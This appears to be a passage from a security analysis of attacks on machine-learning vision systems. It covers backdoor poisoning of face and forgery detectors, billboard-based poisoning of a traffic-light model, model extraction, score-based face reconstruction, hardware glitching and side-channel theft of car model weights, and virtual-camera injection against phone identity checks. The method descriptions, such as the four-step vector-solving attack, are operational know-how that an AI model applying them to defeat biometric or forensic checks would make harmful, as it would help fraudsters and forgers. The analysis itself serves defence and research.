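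A gate's presentation attack detector is a more natural target because it only decides whether a face is live or fake, regardless of identity. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide features of a chosen fake in training pictures of live faces. The altered pictures still look normal to a person checking them. The trained detector then accepts that fake as live but otherwise works properly. This is potentially serious because the detector is the main software check against a printed photo of the passport holder, although an officer can still see someone holding up the photo.

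### False cues beside the road

Carmakers need recordings from public roads, where anyone with a billboard can influence what the cameras record. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) tested an attack of this kind in a driving simulator. A model trained to read traffic lights in one town was 99.57% accurate there but only 65.51% accurate in a second town. This gave the developer a reason to retrain it on recordings from the second town, and ordinary retraining raised its accuracy there to 98.25%.

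An attacker puts electronic billboards next to some of the second town's 37 traffic lights. While the cars are collecting data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. People label the recordings honestly and correctly, but the model learns to use the animals as well as the lights because this reduces its errors. After the retrained model is in service, the attacker changes which animal appears with which colour.

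| Lights with billboards during training | Later accuracy at those lights | Later accuracy at all lights, with billboards moved a few metres |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 60% |
| 37 | 34% | 35% |

With billboards at every light, the model was about as accurate as random guessing among three colours. Even three billboards affected the model at lights where it had never seen a billboard. Retraining only the last layers of the network reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

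The attack is clever because it needs no false labels and no access to the developer's computers, but the set-up makes it look easier than it would be. The model used the car camera's whole view, whereas a system that first locates the traffic light and crops the picture around it would exclude most of the billboard. If a developer collected data in many towns, the share of affected lights would be far smaller than three in 37. An attacker who controls billboards at junctions also has to synchronise them with the lights throughout data collection, then wait for a new release.

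Testers could also find the false cue if they knew to look for it. They would probably miss it on a test drive through the same streets, because the animals would still match the lights. They would be much more likely to find it in a simulation with the billboards removed or shuffled.

#### How a fleet learns

The car in Patel and colleagues' experiment doesn't learn by itself, although they call their attack online poisoning. People label its recordings, and a training run produces a new model. Commercial fleets generally work the same way. The model in each car stays fixed while the car drives, and the company selects recordings for training, tests the new version and then sends it to the cars. The commercial cars that remembered the position of a speed limit sign for a minute were storing a fact about the road, which did not change how they would recognise the next sign.

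An attacker who shows one car a misleading scene a hundred times does not change its model that day, and the scene may never reach the training data. But if the scene is used in training, the resulting error may appear in every car that receives the updated model.

Companies can't use everything their cars record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a set of unofficial notes, software automatically flags driving that could have been better and generates improved versions of the same events as training data. Waymo then tests the new model in simulation and releases it only after a safety review.

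Tesla has patented another way to choose recordings. According to Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps train its AI*, a second network in the car helps pick out useful data when the main one can't confidently classify a situation. The patent doesn't prove that the system is in use. If it is, an attacker could get a scene selected by making it confusing, which is not hard. But whoever labels an unusual scene is more likely to look at it carefully.

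Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025) explains that, before release, the company uses readiness criteria to predict whether the system is safe, and afterwards compares the prediction with results from the road. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that Waymo applies twelve criteria before it enters a new area, uses a new vehicle platform or makes a major software upgrade. Such a review should catch a model that has become worse at driving in general, but it could easily miss a backdoor unless a test happened to include the trigger.

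UN Regulation No. 156, which applies to new cars in the European Union, Japan and some other places, requires carmakers to have an approved system for managing software updates. They must record software versions, assess before release whether an update affects safety or anything the authorities have approved, and protect the update against tampering. If an update fails to install, the car must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state. The United States, where Waymo has most of its cars, has not adopted this regulation.

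These rules make it harder for someone to send a car a false update. They don't require carmakers to check training data for poisoning, and a poisoned model from the carmaker could meet all of them. The requirement to restore an old version covers only failed installations, and it doesn't help a carmaker find a backdoor in a model it installed correctly last year.

### Detectors that need new examples

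Image forensics is more exposed to poisoned public data because detectors go out of date quickly. Each new image generator leaves somewhat different traces, and a detector that has never seen them may miss them. *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector that its developers updated whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%, which happened with 13 generators.

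*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes the straightforward way to update a detector, which is to retrain it on all the data collected so far each time new generators appear. This works but takes more and more computation. Training only on the new pictures takes less computation, but *LiteUpdate* (2025) warns that a detector updated this way can lose its ability to recognise older fakes. A common compromise is to mix in a small sample of the old data.

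*Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to collect images from the internet for detectors that keep learning. The researchers' software retrieved 3,841 articles from fact-checking databases, and a language model picked out 1,539 that discussed AI-generated images. The software then downloaded 10,387 pictures from these articles. A second model compared the pictures with the descriptions in the text and kept 2,884 as fakes. For real photos, the researchers collected 213,674 pictures from news sites and news organisations' social media accounts. They also generated 5,439 images with 19 recent generators.

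Training on this collection raised the average accuracy of one detector from 72.5% to 80.5% and of another from 75.5% to 84.6%. But when people checked 300 of the automatically collected fakes, only about 92% of the labels were right. Some of the pictures were real photos presented as showing a different event. Because about one label in twelve was wrong even without an attacker, a few deliberate errors would be hard to notice.

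An attacker could get pictures into this collection quite easily, but he could not freely choose their labels. If he published striking fakes that all contained the same faint pattern, and fact-checkers debunked them, the detector would learn to connect the pattern with fakes, which is the opposite of what a forger wants. Someone who wanted real photos to look fake could still exploit this by adding the pattern to them. To make fakes pass as real, a forger would have to get a news organisation to publish pictures with the pattern, so that they entered the collection of real photos. This would be much easier if the detector's real photos came from ordinary social media accounts.

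#### Backdoors in face-forgery detectors

In *Poisoned Forgery Face*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed a backdoor for forged-face detectors that needs no false labels. They added a faint pattern to real faces in 10% of the training videos. The detector learns to treat faces with the pattern as real, so a forger can later add the pattern to a fake to evade detection.

Teaching a detector to associate a pattern with real faces is fairly simple if it trains on a collection of real and fake faces. Other detectors train only on real faces and make their own fakes by blending two of them, or two versions of the same one. If the real faces contain the pattern, so do the fakes made from them, and the detector learns to ignore it. To get around this, Liang and colleagues designed a pattern that looks very different after a small shift, because the software shifts one of the faces slightly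 before blending. The original pattern then appears mainly on real faces, and its altered version on fakes.

The measure of success was how often a detector rated a fake with the pattern as more likely to be real than a fake without it. A pattern with no effect would score 50%.

| Detector | Makes its own fakes? | AUC on ordinary faces, before and after poisoning | Fakes with the pattern rated more real |
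|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | No | 0.851, 0.852 | 99.7% |
| SBI | Yes | 0.923, 0.921 | 84.5% |
| Face X-ray | Yes | 0.789, 0.777 | 79.8% |

Four standard methods for removing backdoors barely helped. They included further training on clean data and deleting parts of the network that might contain the backdoor. After each one, the poisoned SBI detector still rated fakes with the pattern as more real at least 81% of the time.

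An outsider is unlikely to control the 10% of a developer's videos that the attack requires, although someone who publishes a popular dataset might. Attackers may need fewer videos if they can choose the labels or the most effective examples. *Real is not True* (2024) describes an attack that selects which samples to poison. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) uses facial features as triggers instead of an added pattern, so an inspector has nothing artificial to find. In that attack, the forger doesn't know the model or the original training data but does get false labels into the data.

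### Does poison survive ordinary training?

There is good reason to doubt many published results. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) repeated four well-known attacks that change training pictures slightly and leave the labels alone. Under conditions close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded 69% to 92% of the time. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they used a more common training method and randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, as most developers do, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time when the network's design differed from the one the attacker had used.

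Some poisoning attacks aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. One such attack succeeded only 7% of the time when that picture was flipped horizontally. A person at a border gate or a sign beside a road never looks exactly the same twice, so this kind of attack would be almost useless there. It could matter more in forensics, where attackers can submit the exact file they prepared.

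Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested six attacks under the same rules. When they trained a new network on 50,000 small images, 500 of them poisoned, five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time and the sixth 26%. On another set of images, the two best attacks reached 32% and 44%. Most of the attacks are therefore much weaker than their original results suggest, but a few are strong enough to worry about.

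This evidence applies best to outsiders who contribute to public data, because they can't choose the labels. It applies much less to an insider like the one Chen and colleagues considered, because pictures with a visible trigger and a false label don't depend on tiny changes that cropping or a new network might spoil.

#### The side that trains last

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason for scepticism. It examines Fawkes and LowKey, two privacy tools that slightly alter a person's photos before they go online, so that a company which collects them will train a model that fails to recognise that person in unaltered pictures. Here the person poisoning the data is the one seeking privacy, and the defender is the company that wants to recognise them.

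The photo-altering tools worked at first. One standard model failed to recognise 55% to 77% of pictures of people who had used them, compared with 8% for everyone else. But a company can run the same public tools on other photos and train its model to ignore the changes. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, the tools no longer gave any protection. A separate detector could identify altered photos with 99.8% precision, so a company could throw them away.

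Or the company can just wait for a better model and train it on the old photos. Fawkes, first released in July 2020, did not work against a model from March 2021. Its developers updated it, but people who had already posted photos couldn't change the copies that companies had collected. If half of someone's photos were altered with the old version and half with the new one, a model that the new version normally defeated failed on only 6% of that person's pictures.

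Developers of forensic detectors and driving software have the same advantage, because the attacker has to choose the poison before the developer chooses the next model, and usually can't see whether the poison worked. This doesn't protect against every kind of poison, though. Fawkes relies on changes that mislead particular networks, and a new network may handle those changes differently. But if training pictures wrongly label everyone in red glasses as the same person, a better network may learn that error just as well as the old one. Waiting for a better model also doesn't prevent the poisoned one from giving wrong answers in the meantime.

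### Keeping poison out, and removing it

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, takes the threat more seriously than the sceptics do and calls it "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". His four main cases include Microsoft's chatbot and manipulations of Wikipedia and LAION, a huge public dataset of captioned pictures, but none of the four involves a border gate, a car or an image detector in use. Still, his advice to assume that some poisoned data will get through is sensible for any developer who collects data from the public, since no single check catches all of it.

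Provenance is a record of where each example came from, who labelled it and who has changed it since. If one example looks suspicious, a developer can use the record to find everything else from the same source. Digital signatures can reveal tampering with the record or the files. They are especially useful for datasets like LAION that list web addresses instead of containing the pictures, because whoever takes over an address can replace the picture. If the list also includes a hash computed from each original file, a developer can detect the replacement. Neither provenance nor a signature shows whether a picture was already poisoned when it was collected.

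The best protection is to need less data from strangers. *EvoKnow* (2026) describes a detector that adapts to each new generator with only ten generated images and reaches an average accuracy of 96.7% on the later generators in a standard test. A developer with access to a generator can make ten images in a few minutes without relying on outsiders. If the developer collects them from the internet, the small number becomes a weakness, because a single poisoned image is a tenth of the data. Developers can also check outside data against a smaller set that they trust. *SAGE* (2026) proposes using verified examples in this way to clean poisoned training data.

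A developer can also wait before training on new data, which gives fact-checkers time to correct mistakes and other people time to discover an attack. The delay is less of a problem for a carmaker than for a forensics developer, because traffic lights look much the same from one year to the next, while new image generators keep appearing. Of the 19 generators that Pantsios and colleagues used, eight came out in November and December 2025. A developer who waited three months before training on new images would have started 2026 with a detector that had seen no examples from those eight.

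If poisoned data gets through anyway, the operator can go back to an earlier version. This is easiest with a stored face template, where the system can delete the suspicious samples and keep the ones from enrolment. A carmaker can reinstall last year's model if it knows the poisoned data arrived after that model was trained. A forensics operator who does the same can no longer recognise the newest fakes.

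It can be hard to tell when to restore an earlier version of a model. Pantsios and colleagues simulated four updates during 2025, and after the third, one detector's AUC on one set of images fell by almost five percentage points, although nobody had attacked it. A drop like this is therefore weak evidence of poisoning, and a good backdoor causes hardly any drop.

If each new version of a model starts from the previous version's weights, deleting the poisoned files is not enough, because the backdoor may already be in those weights. The developer has to go back to weights from before the poisoning and retrain on the remaining data. This is expensive, and the developer can do it only if they kept the old weights and know which files to leave out.

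## Copying the model

Copying a model doesn't change it, so the operator may never notice. The copy does no damage by itself, but an attacker can sell it or use it to prepare an evasion attack in private.

An attacker who can only query the model can copy it by submitting many pictures, recording the answers and training a surrogate to give the same answers. Someone who has the device or program that contains the model can instead try to extract the weights from it.

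### What counts as a copy

An attacker can copy a model exactly by reading out its weights, but not by querying it, because different sets of weights can produce identical answers. For example, swapping two units of a network along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Vassilev and colleagues add that even making a copy that only gives the same answers as the original is computationally prohibitive in general. Attackers who rely on queries therefore settle for an approximation.

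Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found three common measures of success:

- Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the copy classifies correctly.
- Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the original give the same answer, right or wrong.
- Transferability is the share of evasion attacks that fool the copy and also fool the original.

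Suppose a forensic detector and its copy are each right about 90 pictures out of 100, but make their mistakes on different ones. They are equally accurate, yet they agree on only about 80 pictures. Someone who wants to sell the copy may be happy with it. A forger cares only about transferability, meaning whether pictures altered to fool the copy also fool the original. The detector that Carlini and Farid trained to prepare their attack was clearly worse than its target but still good enough for this purpose.

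Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and usually no more than one for each picture in the original model's training set. Attackers who had no real pictures and generated artificial ones typically needed millions of queries. Newer methods need far fewer. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports a copy with 81.58% accuracy on a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, after 5,000 queries that returned only labels. An older method with as many queries reached 12.57%, hardly better than guessing.

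The attacker's choice of pictures also matters. In a test in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the attacker copied a medical image classifier using pictures very different from its training data. The copies were only about 35% to 40% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the original.

These numbers are a poor guide to the cost of copying a commercial face or driving model. Of the 47 papers, 45 tested their attacks on very simple datasets of small images, and none tried to copy a vision transformer, a common type of network today.

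Protecting a model against evasion can also make it easier to copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães, 2022) compared ordinary models with adversarially trained ones. Copies of the adversarially trained models were up to 1.2 times as accurate as copies of the ordinary models, and were made with less than three quarters as many queries. They also inherited some of the resistance to evasion.

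### What a score reveals

Suppose a face-recognition service gives an attacker's picture a similarity score of 41%, then 43% after he makes a small change. He keeps the change, tries another, and continues until the score passes the threshold. This is called hill climbing. If the service returned only "match" or "no match", both pictures would get "no match" and he wouldn't know whether the change had helped. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, therefore argue that a biometric system should return only its decision, and Raff and colleagues recommend the same for face recognition.

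Hill climbing used to take a lot of queries. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, put earlier attacks at between 4,000 and 300,000, which is more than many services allow. Their own attack uses 100 scores per victim and doesn't require a photo of the victim. It relies on the fact that well-trained face models arrange faces in much the same way, so that two faces with a similarity of 0.3 in one model have a similarity of roughly 0.3 in another. It has four steps:

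1. The attacker downloads a face model as a surrogate and uses it to compute vectors x₁ to x₁₀₀ for 100 chosen face pictures.
2. He submits the pictures to the target service, which compares each with the victim's stored face. He converts the scores into cosine similarities s₁ to s₁₀₀.
3. The victim's unknown vector y should then roughly satisfy xᵢ · y = sᵢ for every picture i, and he solves these equations for y.
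4. A second network, trained to turn vectors back into faces, produces a picture whose vector is close to y.

A face vector often has 512 numbers, so 100 equations can't determine it completely. Kim and colleagues lost less information by choosing the 100 pictures to cover the directions in which faces vary most. They also corrected for differences between the surrogate and the target, which requires the target's scores for pairs of the attacker's own pictures. The 100 pictures form 4,950 pairs, but the attacker has to collect these scores only once, however many victims there are.

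On a standard set of face photos, 92.8% of the reconstructed faces passed Amazon's Rekognition service at a confidence threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. On open-source systems, with a threshold that only one in a million ordinary impostors would pass, the success rate ranged from 33% to 89%. Raising the threshold is a weak defence if the service reveals scores.

The attack produces a picture file, which is most useful against a service that accepts uploads. To use it at a gate, the attacker would have to show the face on a screen or turn it into a mask, then get the screen or mask past the officer and the presentation attack detector.

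### Copying a gate's model

A traveller trying to copy the model behind a passport gate gets very few results, and each shows only whether the gate accepted him. Suppose an attacker wants 10,000 results, near the lower end of what many copying experiments used, and the gate allows two attempts per crossing. He would need 5,000 crossings, which would take more than 13 years at one a day. A group of 100 people could do it with 50 crossings each, but every failed attempt could bring an officer over.

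The answers would also be nearly worthless. The average information in an answer that is "yes" with probability p is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

If impostors show their own faces and the gate accepts 0.1% of them, each answer carries about 0.011 bits of information. Ten thousand answers then contain about 114 bits, roughly as much as 14 characters of text. The attacker also can't choose his queries freely, because the gate compares each live face with a signed photo on a passport chip. Testing many different pairs of faces would take many genuine passports.

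If a monitoring station shows the scores, an insider could pass them on. But an insider with that access would probably have easier ways to let somebody through.

Using a model from somewhere else is more practical. An attacker could try to buy the vendor's software, perhaps by posing as a company that wants face recognition for its office doors. The office version may differ from the border version, but it is probably more similar than another vendor's product would be. The sale would leave a customer record, and the vendor may encrypt the software or run it only on its own servers.

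If the vendor offers a public service that returns scores, the attacker may not need the software. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes how to map a vendor's face vectors from such scores. If each vector has d numbers, the attacker takes d faces and collects the scores for all d(d − 1)/2 pairs, which is 130,816 scores for d = 512. From these, the attacker can calculate vectors that match the vendor's except for a rotation of the whole space, which leaves every similarity unchanged. The attacker can then locate any new face with another 512 scores. This is far too many queries for a gate, but a program could send them to an online service.

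The easiest option is to download a public face model, build the attack against it, and hope that the attack also works on the target system. This takes no queries to the target and alerts nobody. The projected-light attack on a commercial face recognition system worked this way, although no officer was watching during the test.

Attackers sometimes don't need to copy a model because its owner has exposed the data and code behind it. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition service whose misconfigured web server gave anyone access to its training data and code. A border authority that secures its own equipment can still be exposed by a supplier's mistake.

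An attacker who could bypass the camera might not need a model. Zhao and colleagues submitted random lists of numbers to biometric systems in place of the features of a real face, voice or movement. One system wrongly accepted only 3% of other people's samples but 78% of the random ones. Each user in these tests had a separate classifier, which was trained to distinguish that user from other people but was never trained on random numbers. A gate that measures the similarity between two vectors works differently, and a traveller cannot send it numbers. The result is more relevant to online identity checks with a poorly protected interface.

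### Taking a car apart

A car's owner has the computer, the model and as much time as they like. In December 2023, three doctoral students from the Technical University of Berlin presented an attack on the computer that runs Tesla's Autopilot. They had bought a circuit board from a local scrap dealer and spent a few hundred euros on tools, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. Notebookcheck reports that the tools cost 600 euros.

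When the computer starts, a security processor checks the digital signature on each piece of software before allowing it to run. The students briefly cut the voltage to this processor during the check, a technique called voltage glitching. This made the processor accept a version of the operating system that allowed remote login. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2024) reports that the students needed several months to get the electrical pulse right, and that the pulse had to fall within a window of 25 millionths of a second. Keysight, which sells test equipment, thinks any professional hardware security laboratory could do the same.

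The students recovered program code, videos and location data from the previous owner's journeys, and a key that identifies the computer to Tesla's servers. Chaos Computer Club's announcement of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, does not list the driving models' weights among what they extracted, and Keysight notes that encryption kept some data out of reach. The 2023 work therefore showed that an outsider could take control of the computer, which is an important step towards copying the model but does not amount to copying it.

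In *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues later attacked Tesla's next computer, known as HW4, in much the same way and found no new protection against glitching. On the one chip they tested, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded. At about 33 attempts a second, that is one success every six seconds once the equipment is ready.

The car downloads the weights in encrypted form, and HW4 decrypts them only inside secure memory in the processor that runs the neural networks. But another processor on the chip handles the key and holds it decrypted in its own memory for a time. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the decrypted key among the things an attacker can extract and consider the weights especially at risk, though they do not present a decrypted model. The chip's root key, its most basic secret, seemed to be safe.

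*Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* (Katze, 2025) describes a flaw in the start-up code of the Nvidia Tegra X2, a chip that Tesla used in two earlier versions of Autopilot. No software update can remove the flaw, because the code is a permanent part of the chip. Katze began by trying to revive an augmented-reality headset that contains the same chip, so research on a very different product can reveal a flaw that also affects cars.

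#### Listening to the chip

An attacker may be able to recover a model's weights without breaking the software's protection, by measuring the chip's power use and radio emissions, which vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes cars, drones and smart cameras as particularly susceptible to these side-channel attacks, because people can often get at the hardware and attach probes.

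In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used radio emissions to read weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson computers, which companies build into robots and other devices. A network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results in small steps. The attacker records the emissions for many known inputs. For each guess at a weight, the attacker then calculates how strong the emission should be at that step for each input. The guess that best fits the recordings is probably right, and the attacker moves on to the next weight.

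Recording took ten days on the older computer and one day on the newer one. Lining up the recordings took another day or two. Each weight then took five or six minutes to recover. At five minutes each, a million weights would take one machine about nine and a half years, but 1,000 machines in parallel could finish in three and a half days. The attacker also has to know the network's design and have a second, identical device to practise on. Tesla uses its own chips, so these times don't apply directly to its cars.

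Nvidia responded by advising users to prevent physical access. This is reasonable for a camera in a locked cabinet, but a carmaker can't keep its customers away from their own cars.

Protected hardware can block unsigned software, encrypt stored weights and tie a key to one chip, so that a stolen file is useless elsewhere. These measures make copying harder, but the chip has to use the actual weights to process a picture, and while it does so it consumes power and emits radio waves that an attacker can measure. The carmaker also has to protect every car it sells, because a copy taken from any one of them matches every car with the same model. With that copy, the attacker would avoid the poor transfer that defeated most of the altered signs in tests on commercial cars.

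Strong protection also has a downside for the public. Kühnapfel and colleagues in Berlin point out that it keeps independent experts from getting camera recordings and other data that could help explain a crash. They expect such analysis to become harder.

### Forensic tools and their limits

Image forensics has no single answer to the question of access, because developers offer detectors in very different ways.

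| Access | What an attacker can get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Free answers, often with a score | Daily limits and checks against automated use |
| Paid interface | Thousands of answers through a program | Price, and an account that may identify the attacker |
| Downloadable detector | The weights themselves | None, unless the developer vets users |
| Tool restricted to police | Normally nothing | The attacker needs an insider, a leak or a good surrogate |

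Someone who downloads a detector already has an exact copy. In the other three cases, the quality of the copy depends on how many answers the attacker gets and how detailed they are. Oliynyk and colleagues report that attackers can make better copies from scores than from labels, and better still from explanations, such as a map of the regions that most influenced the answer. Forensic tools that mark suspect regions probably also reveal a lot about the model, because each answer contains information about every part of the picture.

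If a website allows each account 20 pictures a day, one account would need 500 days to collect 10,000 answers, while 100 accounts would need five. Vassilev and colleagues warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get round query limits. A paid interface may be less of an obstacle than a daily limit, since 10,000 answers would cost $100 at an illustrative price of one cent per picture.

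The same limit could be a serious problem for an honest newsroom that receives 200 pictures after an earthquake, because checking them on one account would take ten days. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card to register, to make opening many accounts more expensive. But this excludes people without a card, and a journalist may have good reasons not to leave a name with a picture from a confidential source.

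Coarser answers have a similar trade-off. If a change to a fake lowers its score from 87.3% to 87.1%, a forger who can see both numbers knows that the change helped. If the site rounds to the nearest ten, he sees 90% both times and has to make bigger changes to see any effect. An analyst loses less from rounding, since such a small difference means very little. But an answer of only "real" or "fake" would hide the difference between a doubtful case and a clear one, which the analyst needs.

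Even yes-or-no answers help a forger more than they help an impostor at a gate. The forger can start with a real photo that the detector accepts and blend it with his fake, always testing the midpoint between the last accepted picture and the last rejected one. Each answer halves the remaining distance, so ten answers locate the detector's boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. He can then search along the boundary for a picture closer to his fake. An impostor has no similar starting point, because any face that the gate accepts for that passport would already get him through.

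A service can also look for suspicious queries. A forger who improves one picture by trial and error submits a long series of near-copies, and Kim and colleagues cite work showing that providers can detect such patterns. The service has to allow some repetition, because an honest analyst also submits several versions of a picture, such as a crop and a higher-quality copy. Someone collecting answers to train a surrogate is less obvious, because they can use a different picture every time.

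Restricting a detector to the police prevents all of these queries, but it also stops journalists and researchers from using the detector or measuring its errors. Attackers may still fool the restricted detector, because attacks prepared on a varied set of public detectors often transfer to others. If the police run the tool on rented servers that they share with other customers, the hardware may also leak details of the model. Mohammadi and colleagues describe attackers who recover such details by measuring how a model affects a shared processor's memory and timing.

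### Theft or preparation

*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) distinguishes copying a model to use or sell it (theft) from copying it to prepare another attack (reconnaissance).

Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model makes much sense. A copy is at best as good as the original, so the thief is always behind, and building a new model is often easier than copying one. In one experiment they discuss, researchers copied an online translation model for one pair of languages. The real product covered more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times and collect real sentences in every language.

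This argument is good for many products, but it is weaker when the original was extremely expensive to build. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate of over $100 million for training large language models such as GPT-4. They also mention a suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, but add that no definitive evidence has confirmed it. A driving model may also be worth stealing, because a rival would otherwise have to collect and label huge numbers of recordings. The rival would still have to adapt the stolen model to different cameras and a different car.

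The argument is much weaker against reconnaissance, where an attacker copies a model to prepare an attack on it. A company that sells a forensic detector has to make it work on pictures from many cameras and generators, keep false alarms low and update it regularly. A forger's surrogate needs almost none of this, as long as it responds to changes in one kind of picture much as the real detector does. The forger can often start from a free detector and adjust it using a few thousand of the real detector's outputs.

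But if any convincing picture will do, the forger can usually get one through by uploading a few different fakes. Using 5,000 queries to build a surrogate makes sense only if he needs one particular picture to pass or expects to use the surrogate many times.

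## What happens when the setting changes but the model does not

Border gates, cars and forensic tools differ in both task and setting, so it is hard to tell which difference makes an attack realistic. Following one task into a new setting helps. For example, people now match their face to their passport on their own phones, driverless trucks work inside fenced mines, and some cameras sign their photos so that viewers can check where a file came from.

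These case comparisons are not controlled experiments. A phone differs from a border gate in who owns the camera, but also in lighting, camera quality, number of attempts and who the attackers are. The cases are good evidence of which attacks a change of setting makes possible, but not of how much fraud the change causes.

### A face check on the user's own phone

Many banks and government offices let people prove their identity from home. The user photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software compares the two, much as a passport gate does. The main difference is that the user has more control over the input, because they own the camera and the device it is built into. There is also no officer watching.

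Injection attacks, which made little sense at a gate, become practical here. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, sorts them into two kinds. In one, the attacker replaces the camera with something the service accepts as a camera. This may be a virtual camera (a program that plays a video to any app requesting a camera picture) or an emulator (a program that imitates a whole phone on a computer). In the other, the real camera works normally, but the attacker swaps its pictures on their way to the face-recognition software. For example, he can alter the app so that its command for fetching a camera picture fetches his video instead.

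Services often ask the user to blink or turn their head. A recording can pass this check only if the attacker knows the instructions in advance. The draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences, and five movements in random order give 120. But live face-swapping software can put the victim's face over the attacker's while the attacker follows the instructions.

An attacker can fool some apps without a fake video. If an app checks that a live person is present and then uploads a separate picture for comparison, the attacker can pass the first check with his own face and replace the upload with the victim's photo. *Living a Lie* (2024), a study from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, scanned 18,096 apps and found 802 that used face-recognition libraries the researchers recognised. More than half of the libraries they examined had weak security, which affected about 40% of the apps.

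#### The tax-invoice fraud

The best-known injection case is the fraud against a tax office in Shanghai that Raff and colleagues mention. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by a US non-profit, two people bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market and registered accounts in the victims' names. They also bought cheap phones with a modified version of Android and a virtual camera app. ID Tech reports that one of these phones cost 1,650 yuan, or roughly $250. Other software turned the photos into videos with blinking eyes, and the virtual camera fed these to the face check. Once inside the tax system, they sent out false invoices.

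The pair may have earned far less from the fraud than the $77 million that MITRE says they collected, because that figure is probably the face value of their fake invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives the value of the invoices as $76.2 million, and Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports false invoices totalling more than 500 million yuan. Shine also reports that a court jailed the pair and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

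#### A wig and a forged licence

In another ATLAS case, the attacker did not tamper with the camera. Between October 2020 and December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He put photos of himself in wigs on forged driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the same wig for the selfie required by the identity service ID.me. The face matcher correctly matched the two pictures, but the service had accepted a false document. He received at least $3.4 million and later went to prison.

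A passport gate would have checked the digital signature on the chip, but a photo of a plastic licence has no such signature. Recent official tests suggest that checking photographed identity documents is still a weak point. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven systems that do this, and only one met its security target, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The same programme tested 18 systems for detecting presentation attacks, and the best one missed none, as Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports. These attacks took place in front of a real camera, so the result is only weak evidence about detecting injected video.

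#### Detecting a virtual camera

A service can also test whether the camera is real. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes software that requests several changes to the camera's picture size or frame rate and measures how it responds. In one example, a real camera took more than 50 times as long as a virtual one to make four of six changes, because it had to adjust its hardware. The virtual camera also stopped increasing its picture size after the fourth request.

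The researchers work for Verigram, an identity-verification company, but their results are not flattering. They used 32,812 sessions, of which 2,812 were attacks:

| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

No bank would turn away two thirds of its customers to catch 99% of virtual cameras, so this check is useful only alongside others. An attacker could also make a virtual camera respond more slowly, though Kurmankhojayev and colleagues think manipulating the responses would take more effort than it is worth. That may be true for one attacker working alone, but a programmer could do it once and sell the result to many attackers.

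#### Testing standards and device attestation

Europe has had a common way to test these defences since November 2024, when the standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), known as CEN/TS 18099. The specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on it, is planned for publication in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a testing laboratory. ISO/IEC is also considering a separate standard for testing deepfake detection.

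Under the draft, testers give each successful attack points for difficulty. They count the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it takes, how hard it is to get hold of the product and the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone supervises the user. They give one score for developing the attack and another for repeating it, then add the two. A product passes at the "substantial" level if it resists every attack that scores below 40, even if a harder one succeeds. It should also reject no more than about 15% of genuine users, a generous limit.

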